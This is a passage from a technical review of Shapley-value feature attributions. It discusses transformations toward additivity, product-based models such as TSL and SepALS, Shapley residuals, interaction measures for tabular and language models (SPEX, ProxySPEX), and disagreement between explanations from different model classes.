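2. With the $\gamma_j$ fixed, it sorts the coalitions by their original values and finds the non-decreasing sequence of transformed values that is closest to the sums of the $\gamma_j$. This is isotonic regression. Whenever a transformed value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both by their weighted average.

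She proves that, with a small enough step size, the updates in the first step never increase the error. This does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best solution.

The fitting criterion uses only the order of the coalitions' values, since $T$ can stretch the gaps between them freely. For the product at (10, 2), any positive numbers with $\gamma_1>\gamma_2$ fit perfectly, so the criterion doesn't favor the logarithm's 77 and 23 percent over other such splits. More features impose more restrictions, but not always enough to determine the split.

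In one simulation by She, the contributions of ten features doubled from one feature to the next, and the method closely recovered six different transformations, including a fifth root and an exponential. But contributions that tripled from one feature to the next would also fit perfectly, because they would put all the coalitions in the same order. The algorithm's starting values, which are proportional to the original coalition values, probably helped it find the intended answer.

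Another simulation tested whether the method finds the right features when only three matter. With 25 features, it found those three in all 100 runs at the four lowest noise levels. At the two highest levels, it found 91 and 62 percent of them on average. It was less successful at estimating the sizes of their contributions. On a scale where 100 means the estimated and true contributions are proportional, the score for 25 features fell from 88 at the lowest noise level to 52 at the highest.

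She's experiments mostly explain a whole model instead of one prediction. The value of a coalition of features is then how well a model performs with only those features, for example the share of variance it explains ($R^2$). Even when the data came from a linear model, this game was often far from additive if features were correlated or irrelevant. The lack of additivity here comes from the performance measure and the data, not from interactions in the model.

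Three experiments on real data compared pairs of performance measures. For Boston house prices, the measures were the negative mean squared error and an exponential function of it that gives less weight to large errors. With ordinary Shapley values, switching to the second measure moved distance to employment centres from a minor feature to the top one and gave several features negative scores. The new method's scores hardly changed. Results were similar for German credit data and diabetes data.

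The changes in the ordinary scores confirm that they depend on the scale. The new scores are stable by design, so their stability is weaker evidence that they are correct. In all three experiments, the second measure is an increasing function of the first, so both put the coalitions in the same order and lead to the same optimisation problem.

She also predicted the volume of prostate tumours from eight clinical features. Ordinary Shapley values ranked the spread of cancer to the seminal vesicles third, with over 10 percent of the total importance, while the new method gave it almost none. She considers the new result correct because standard variable-selection methods also drop this feature, which has a p-value of 0.6 in the full regression. But that p-value reflects only what the feature adds once all the others are known. The Shapley value also counts what a feature contributes when related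 features are missing, so the two measures can differ without either being wrong.

### Games that no increasing transformation can make additive

If $T(v(S))$ is exactly the sum of the $\gamma_j$, adding feature $i$ to any coalition always changes the transformed value by the same $\gamma_i$. Because $T$ is strictly increasing, this rules out several kinds of game:

- *A feature is worth nothing alone but adds something to a coalition.* Being worth nothing alone requires $\gamma_i=0$, so the feature could never add anything. This excludes AND, $x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of zeros, and Kumar and colleagues' centred product.
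- *A feature raises the value of some coalitions and lowers that of others.* This excludes XOR and $x_1-2x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), again with baselines of zeros.
- *A feature is worth something alone but adds nothing to some coalition.* This excludes OR, where one feature already produces the full output. It also excludes games in which a coalition is worth as much as its best member. She fits such a game closely with a very steep $T$, but the fit becomes exact only in the limit.
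- *Two features change places in the ranking when a third joins them.* In $x_1+2x_2x_3$, the first feature alone is worth more than the second alone, but with the third present the second is worth more.

These conditions exclude most of the examples that critics use against Shapley values. She argues that much apparent interaction is a distortion caused by how people measure a coalition's value, and that one should remove this distortion before looking for real interactions. This is plausible for measures of performance. But for a single prediction in euros, an interaction in euros is part of what the model does, and someone who wants the prediction explained in euros needs to know about it.

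### Building the model from products

Instead of transforming the output of an existing model, one can train a model whose parts are products from the start. Liu and Hiabu do this with Tensor Separation Learning (TSL). By "separable" they mean multiplicatively separable. Their model has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{R}\Bigl(\lambda_+^{(\ell)}\prod_j m_{+,j}^{(\ell)}(x_j)-\lambda_-^{(\ell)}\prod_j m_{-,j}^{(\ell)}(x_j)\Bigr)$$

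Each of the $R$ stages is the difference between two products, each with one positive factor per feature. The algorithm fits one stage at a time to the errors left by the earlier stages. It starts with constant factors, then repeatedly splits a feature's range in two and adjusts the factors on either side. After each stage, it re-estimates the weights $\lambda$ of all stages together.

The older approach, from Beylkin and colleagues, uses a plain sum of products whose factors may be negative. Liu and Hiabu implement it as SepALS, which builds each factor from a fixed set of simple curves. SepALS updates one feature's factors at a time while holding the others fixed, so each update is an ordinary least-squares problem.

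Negative factors make individual curves hard to read. The product $x_1x_2$ equals $(-x_1)(-x_2)$, so a rising curve for $x_1$ could just as well be a falling one. With positive factors, a larger factor always makes its product larger, and negative outputs come only from the subtraction. One can then rewrite a stage as

$$2\,b(x)\sinh\bigl(d(x)\bigr),\qquad b(x)=b_0\prod_j b_j(x_j),\qquad d(x)=d_0+\sum_j d_j(x_j)$$

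where $b_j=\sqrt{m_{+,j}\,m_{-,j}}$ and $d_j=\tfrac12\ln(m_{+,j}/m_{-,j})$. Liu and Hiabu call $b$ the backbone and $d$ the tilt. The function sinh is increasing and has the same sign as its argument, so the backbone determines how large a stage's output can be and the tilt determines its sign. The tilt is a sum with one term per feature.

Liu and Hiabu show that one can recover the factors from partial-dependence curves. Such a curve gives the average output when one feature has a chosen value and the others vary as in the data. For a single product $h(x)=\prod_k h_k(x_k)$, the chosen feature's factor comes out of the average:

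$$E\bigl[h(x_j,X_{-j})\bigr]=h_j(x_j)\;E\Bigl[\prod_{k\ne j}h_k(X_k)\Bigr]$$

The second term is a constant, so the curve has the same shape as the factor, even if the features are correlated. Positive factors guarantee that this constant is not zero. In Kumar and colleagues' centred product, the constant is zero, so all the curves are flat. The result applies to each product separately, so using it requires access to the model's parts. The partial dependence of the whole model can still cancel out.

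### A test with a hidden interaction

To demonstrate this, Liu and Hiabu generated data from

$$y=x_1^2\,x_2\,(1+x_3)$$

plus a little noise. The features are independent and normally distributed with averages of 0, −1 and −1. Since $1+x_3$ averages zero, the partial-dependence curve for $x_1$ is flat, although $x_1$ has a strong effect on most individual outputs. After extensive tuning, they trained TSL, XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) and an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up curves for single features and some pairs. All three gave nearly flat curves for $x_1$. But the separate curves for TSL's two products showed its quadratic effect.

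This is a weakness of partial dependence, not necessarily of Shapley values. At the input (2, −1, 0), the function's exact Shapley values are −1.5, 0 and −2.5, so $x_1$ gets a substantial score. Liu and Hiabu acknowledge that plotting the output against $x_1$ for individual cases also shows the effect, but this produces many overlapping curves that one must then summarise.

They conclude from the first stage's curves that $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect only the size of the output, while $x_3$ determines its sign. This is true of the first stage but not of the function, which also changes sign when $x_2$ crosses zero. Because $x_2$ has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it is positive in about a quarter of the data.

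A single stage cannot represent this function exactly. At $x_2=0$ the output is zero for every $x_3$, so the two products would need proportional factors for $x_3$, but then $x_3$ could never change the sign of the output. Requiring positive factors therefore means that any product in which two inputs can change sign needs more than one stage.

SepALS does not have this restriction, and it recovered the formula with a single product. Its factors were approximately $-0.57x_1^2$, $-0.45x_2$ and $-0.33(1+x_3)$, with an overall weight of −11.84. Multiplying the factors and the weight gives back the original function. The typical prediction error was 0.261, close to the noise level of 0.25. The minus signs are arbitrary, but a reader who considers all the factors together can read the formula correctly.

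### Accuracy on 27 data sets

Liu and Hiabu also compared the models on 27 standard regression data sets. They classed TSL, SepALS, EBM and two tree ensembles restricted to very shallow trees as interpretable. Within this group, TSL with at most two or ten stages was among the top three on 17 data sets. SepALS was best on 13 data sets, and TSL and EBM were best on 5 each. Each result comes from a single split into training and test data, so small differences are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

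The table shows the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) on four of the data sets. The last column gives the error for the best of three tree ensembles with deeper trees.

| Data set | TSL, up to 10 stages | SepALS, up to 2 products | SepALS, up to 10 products | EBM | Best deep-tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mobility (socmob) | 9.48 | 7.73 | 22.88 | 20.21 | 17.65 |
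| Auction verification | 624 | 997 | 682 | 1,738 | 369 |
| California house prices | 49,376 | 195,728 | 62,162 | 48,866 | 44,971 |
| Red wine quality | 0.644 | 0.614 | 0.611 | 0.599 | 0.541 |

On the socmob data, TSL's error is little more than half that of the best tree ensemble. Liu and Hiabu explain that these data are known to be additive on a logarithmic scale, which suits a model made of products. The tree ensembles might have come closer if they had predicted the logarithm. At least one of the two versions of TSL beat all three deep-tree ensembles on only 4 of the 27 data sets.

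The benchmark gives little reason to think that positive factors improve accuracy. Liu and Hiabu also tested a version with one unrestricted product per stage and up to four stages, which allows as many products as two ordinary stages. The ordinary version was better on 14 of the 26 data sets on which the unrestricted version finished, worse on 11 and tied on one, though Liu and Hiabu stress the data sets on which the ordinary version was better. The case for positive factors therefore depends mainly on how much easier they make the model to read.

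### What the new model costs

TSL's curves are not unique. If the data occupy only part of the possible range of inputs, enlarging one factor and shrinking another can leave every prediction for the data unchanged. Noise also allows different sets of factors to fit almost equally well. In one demonstration, Liu and Hiabu fitted the same stage to 389 random resamples of a data set and got curves with two clearly different shapes. Averaging the curves would have obscured both shapes, so the algorithm kept only the 39 fits most similar to a reference fit. A reader who sees only the final curves might think they are the only possible description.

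Liu and Hiabu recommend EBM for data that are largely additive. A sum is an awkward target for products, although a single stage can come close by subtracting two large numbers:

$$100\Bigl(1+\frac{x_1}{100}\Bigr)\Bigl(1+\frac{x_2}{100}\Bigr)-100=x_1+x_2+\frac{x_1x_2}{100}$$

Reading $x_1+x_2$ directly is much easier.

TSL also explains a single prediction differently, with contributions from stages that add up exactly to the output but aren't divided among the features within each stage. For one district in the Californian desert, the model predicted a house value of 149,491 dollars. The first stage contributed 298,745 dollars, and the third subtracted 115,753. Most of the first stage's size came from longitude and latitude, but TSL doesn't assign either of them an amount in dollars. A model with ten stages and eight features can have about 150 factor curves, so it is hard to read in full.

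Finally, TSL's factors explain only TSL's own predictions. A bank that has to explain a decision made by its existing tree ensemble can't use them, even if TSL is equally accurate, because the two models may compute the same prediction in different ways. The bank could train TSL to imitate the ensemble's predictions, but the explanation would then be reliable only where the imitation is close.

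## How far trained models depart from separability, and how people read the scores

A bank that keeps its tree ensemble can still compute Shapley values for it. Those scores leave out more when the model's features interact more strongly. Researchers have measured this for single predictions, for small models of tabular data and for language models, and their results differ widely.

### Shapley residuals

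In *Shapley Residuals* (2021), Kumar, Scheidegger and two colleagues, who had earlier criticised Shapley values with the product example, proposed accompanying each score with a warning signal called the residual. It measures what is lost when the Shapley value averages marginal contributions that differ from coalition to coalition.

To calculate it, draw every coalition as a point and connect two points if the coalitions differ by one feature. Each connection gets a number, the marginal contribution of the feature that joins. For feature $i$, keep the numbers on its own connections and set all the others to zero. Call this list $\nabla_i v$. Then look for a game $v_i$, with $v_i(\emptyset)=0$, whose own differences $\nabla v_i$ come as close as possible to the list by least squares. The residual is the part that remains:

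$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i$$

Stern and Tettenhorst showed in 2019 that the value $v_i(N)$ of the full coalition in this best-fitting game is the Shapley value of feature $i$. The residual is zero exactly when feature $i$ does not interact with any other feature in the game.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the hour of the day and the light level. For hour 10 and a light reading of 320, the coalitions have these values:

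| Known features | Average predicted probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.01 |

The light reading raises the probability by 0.16 on its own but lowers it by 0.24 once the hour is known. Light's Shapley value is the average of these, −0.04, so a reader might conclude that light hardly matters here. The best-fitting game for light gives 0.06 to light alone, 0.10 to the hour alone and −0.04 to both, and it misses each of the four differences by 0.10. The residual therefore has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 0.20, compared with 0.29 for light's own list of contributions.

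The ratio of these lengths is 0.69, close to the maximum of 0.71 for two features, which occurs when the two contributions are equal and opposite. In the rent model with an interaction, the ratio is only 0.02 for the area and 0.05 for the distance, so the Shapley values lose very little there.

The residuals also distinguish the three models that all gave scores of (1, 1, 1). For $x_1+x_2+x_3$ the ratios are all zero. For $x_1+2x_2x_3$ they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and for $3x_1x_2x_3$ they are about 0.65 for every feature.

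Adding up the residuals of several features tests whether the group interacts with the other features. In $x_1+2x_2x_3$, the residuals of the second and third features sum to zero because these two interact only with each other. With an interventional value function, a nonzero sum proves that the model is not separable between the group and the other features. A non-separable model can still give a zero sum at a particular input, because the interaction can vanish there.

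With a conditional value function, residuals also reflect dependence between features in the data. For the model $x_1+3x_2$ at (1, 1), with standard normal features whose correlation is $\alpha$, the scores are $1+\alpha$ and $3-\alpha$, and both residuals have length $2\alpha$. At a correlation of 0.9, the scores are 1.9 and 2.1, even though a change in $x_2$ has three times the effect of the same change in $x_1$. The residual of 1.8 is a reason to doubt the interventional reading, but it doesn't show whether the model or the data caused the problem.

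The occupancy example comes from a data set of 20,560 records. Given one occupied and one empty case, the tree ranked the occupied one higher 99.1 percent of the time. Among 1,000 test cases, Kumar and colleagues found a cluster with scores for light near zero and large residuals. Even an accurate tree with two features and three levels can therefore produce the kind of cancellation that critics describe.

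They also give an invented admissions rule, $f=g+d-2gd$, where $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and $d$ is 1 for the first department and −1 for the second. Applicants are admitted if $f$ is positive. A woman who applies to the first department gets 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero, both of the woman's Shapley values are zero. The residuals are as large as they can be relative to the contributions.

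Residuals diagnose the problem without repairing it. Kumar and colleagues accept this objection and say that residuals are not an explanation method. A user can learn from the residual for light that the score is unreliable, but has to look at the four coalition values to find out why. The computation required strengthens the objection, because an exact residual needs the values of all coalitions. This limits the method to 20 or 30 features, and anyone who has all those values can also compute every dividend. The advantage of residuals is that there is only one per feature.

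### How much tabular models interact

To compare whole models, Bordt and von Luxburg calculate the average size of the sets of features behind a model's predictions, weighting each set by the absolute value of its dividend:

$$\frac{E\bigl[\sum_S |S|\,|d_x(S)|\bigr]}{E\bigl[\sum_S |d_x(S)|\bigr]}$$

Here $d_x(S)$ is the dividend of $S$ at input $x$, computed with an interventional value function, and the averages are over the data. An additive model has a degree of 1, leaving the constant aside. The single flat in the rent example has dividends of 120, 48 and 8, so the calculation gives (120 + 48 + 2 × 8)/176, or about 1.05.

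They trained four types of model on four data sets with at most ten features each. Two data sets came from the 2016 US census in California. The models predicted whether a person earns over $50,000 in one and whether a person commutes for more than 20 minutes in the other. The remaining two were the German credit data and a small set of flower measurements.

| Model type | What they found |
|---|---|
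| Sum of single-feature curves (GAM) | No interactions by construction, and fairly good accuracy |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Some interaction, by an amount that depends on the data |
| Random forest | Very high degrees of interaction in an income prediction they examined |
| Nearest neighbours | Very high degree, but often lower accuracy than the GAM |

On the more complex data sets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the GAM. But some models contained far more interactions than they needed for this small gain.

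Bordt and von Luxburg report large differences between models and, for some of them, a great deal of high-order interaction. Their study is therefore not evidence that higher-order interactions barely exist in explanations of single predictions. It supports the narrower claim that a model without interactions can often predict tabular data nearly as well as one with them.

The high degrees do not seem to be a sampling error either. For the nearest-neighbour model of commuting times, estimates from 500 background cases contained false interactions of orders four and five, some of which disappeared with 5,000 cases. But increasing the number to all 133,549 cases changed the results very little.

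A high degree can make a model seem more complicated than it is. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of ten features is present. With all ten present and a baseline of zeros, each of the 1,023 nonempty sets has a dividend of 1 or −1, so the average degree is about 5, even though the rule fits in one short sentence. Bordt and von Luxburg make a similar point about nearest neighbours, where one can explain a prediction by showing the similar cases behind it.

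### Interactions in language models

A language model may have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so nobody can calculate all its dividends. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few interactions that matter most. It replaces some of the words or sentences in a text with a placeholder, runs the model, and records a number such as the log-probability of the model's original answer. The value function is thus a baseline version with the placeholder as the baseline.

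SPEX describes the resulting game with a Fourier transform instead of dividends:

$$v(S)=\sum_T(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

For a nonempty set $T$, the Fourier coefficient $F(T)$ is half the difference between the average output when an even number of the inputs in $T$ are visible and the average output when an odd number are. It is robust to noise because it averages over all the coalitions. A dividend for five inputs is more sensitive to noise because it adds and subtracts 32 separate outputs, so their errors accumulate.

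The search relies on most coefficients being close to zero. It has three steps:

1. SPEX chooses the hidden inputs in patterns that sort the coefficients into 256 groups and reveal only the sum of each group. It does this three times with different groupings. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the sum is close to that coefficient.
2. It repeats the runs with slightly shifted patterns. Each shift either flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which inputs the coefficient involves. The sequence of signs therefore identifies the set $T$. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can identify the set even if noise has reversed some signs.
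3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from all the groups they belong to. This may leave another group with a single large coefficient, so the search continues until it finds no more.

With these settings, a text with 1,000 to 2,000 inputs requires about 43,000 runs of the model.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts the output when a random selection of inputs is hidden. They calculated it as $R^2$, the share of variation explained. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The additive fit in the table uses Banzhaf values, which are the best single-input scores when all coalitions count equally.

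| Task and length of input | Additive fit | SPEX | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| Questions about several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | −0.31 |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
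| Questions that require counting or arithmetic, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.23 |

If an output is the product of its inputs, so that it is 1 when all of them are visible and 0 otherwise, the best additive fit explains 67 percent of the variation for two inputs, 43 percent for three and 27 percent for four. By this measure, an additive fit was worse for the model that answered questions about 8 to 15 sentences than for a product of three inputs. Outputs on short film reviews were much closer to additive.

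Interactions of moderate order account for most of the difference. For the short questions, adding pairs to the additive fit raised its faithfulness from 0.38 to 0.63, adding sets of three raised it to 0.77, and adding sets of four raised it to 0.84. SPEX did not always beat fits that include every set up to a given size. With 16 to 31 sentences, for example, a fit with all sets up to size three reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. The advantage of SPEX is that it still works when there are too many sets to compute such a fit.

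The SHAP column makes Shapley values look worse than they are. As Kang and colleagues note, Shapley values are meant to add up to the model's output on the full text, not to predict its output on random selections from that text. A typical random selection hides about half the text, while the regression behind Kernel SHAP gives most weight to texts that are almost complete or almost empty. Estimation error probably also contributes to the extremely low score for long reviews. Comparing SPEX with the additive fit is fairer, and SPEX scores 0.07 to 0.49 higher. But this gain is in predicting the model's behaviour on texts with large parts missing, which users may never give it.

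The most faithful explanation may not match how people understand a text. For the questions about several articles, human annotators had marked the sentences needed for the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two other interaction methods did, and in one text of 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked only which sentences were needed, not how they combine. The match is therefore stronger evidence that SPEX finds relevant sentences than that it finds the right interactions.

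Kang and colleagues also tested an explanation by changing the input. They gave a small Llama model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people, and the model answered correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in an irrelevant final sentence about stretching before pulling the lever. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent. But these were scores for single words, so other methods that score single words might also have pointed to that sentence.

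Because SPEX requires so much computation, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed a second method, *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a set of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In 20 samples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, on average more than 80 percent of the sets formed by removing one input from an important set were also important.

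ProxySPEX uses this pattern by hiding random selections of inputs and training boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from which inputs remain visible. Decision trees suit the task because they build interactions one split at a time. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. On four data sets, its explanations were about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than single-input scores from a sparse linear regression, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs.

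A function's Fourier coefficients can be hierarchical even when smaller sets of its inputs produce nothing by themselves. With a baseline of zeros, $x_1x_2x_3$ has a single dividend at (1, 1, 1), so no pair of inputs produces anything. Yet it is perfectly hierarchical in the Fourier sense, with eight coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of its inputs. Interactions like XOR lack this hierarchy because, apart from the constant, they have only one nonzero coefficient, for all their inputs together. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do worse on functions without the hierarchy.

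Knowing the interactions also helped in choosing which parts of a model to remove. Butler and colleagues removed attention heads, the components that relate parts of a text to each other, from a Llama model that answered history questions. The model was consistently more accurate when they chose the heads with ProxySPEX than when they used single-head scores or the best of 5,000 random selections. All these language models are small by current standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over to newer ones.

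### Accurate models with different explanations

Two models can make the same prediction and still get different attributions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 data sets. The study compared the models' SHAP scores only on cases where all five predicted the same class, about 68 percent of the total. It used rank correlation to measure how closely two feature rankings agreed, where 1 means identical order.

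Pairs of tree ensembles had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. The tree ensembles were also slightly more accurate, averaging between 81.8 and 82.7 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for the logistic regression. On data about criminal defendants, the ensemble XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and the logistic regression gave the most to age, even for defendants whom both classed as high-risk.

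Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can represent but a linear model cannot. The paper's theoretical claim is that the gap disappears whenever interactions are absent, but it can remain because trees can also represent curves. For example, suppose the true function is $x_1^2+x_2$, which has no interactions, and the features are independent and symmetric around zero. A linear model gives $x_1$ no weight, while a tree ensemble can give it a large score. The study also used different SHAP algorithms for the trees and the logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap.

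A further comparison included neural networks, which can represent interactions as well as trees can:

| Pair of model types | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 |

Neural networks and trees do not agree with each other more than either agrees with linear models, which suggests that interactions are not the main cause.

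The paper's main control experiment trained XGBoost twice on the same data with different random seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1. With default settings, XGBoost uses little or no randomness, so the two runs probably produced the same model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much two different tree ensembles should agree. Comparing tree ensembles with a GAM would isolate interactions better, because a GAM can fit curves but not interactions.

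Even if two models' scores disagreed completely, that would not show that either set is wrong. A logistic regression is additive on the log-odds scale, so its interventional scores on that scale capture its game without losing information. The disagreement is a problem for people who treat the scores as facts about defendants or borrowers, because each set describes only the model it was computed from.

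### What readers do with the scores

The criticism that Shapley values give uninformative credit depends on the interventional reading. Kumar and colleagues also argue that users misunderstand what Shapley values represent and what they can do with them. As evidence, they cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues of how data scientists use interpretability tools.

Trained researchers sometimes misread the scores too, as the cancer-trial analysis by Ruishan Liu and colleagues and the published errors that Sarpong and Commey find show. These examples don't establish how often researchers misread the scores, or how often interactions are the cause.

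A general test of whether SHAP helps people make decisions could not settle this either, because poor performance might be due to interactions, curved effects, correlated features or a confusing chart. To isolate interactions, one could show participants the scores (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, without saying whether they come from $x_1+x_2+x_3$ or from $3x_1x_2x_3$, and ask how far the output would fall if the first feature returned to zero. An answer of 1 would be right for the sum but wrong for the product, where the output falls by 3. Comparing answers given with and without residuals or interaction scores would show whether the extra information helps.

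Kumar and colleagues don't settle whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that users may misread residuals too. Kang and colleagues say that working through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues find interactions harder to read than single-feature scores. In Butler and colleagues' tests, ProxySPEX needed about 200 Fourier coefficients for a single input to keep its full faithfulness, far more than most people would read to understand one prediction.
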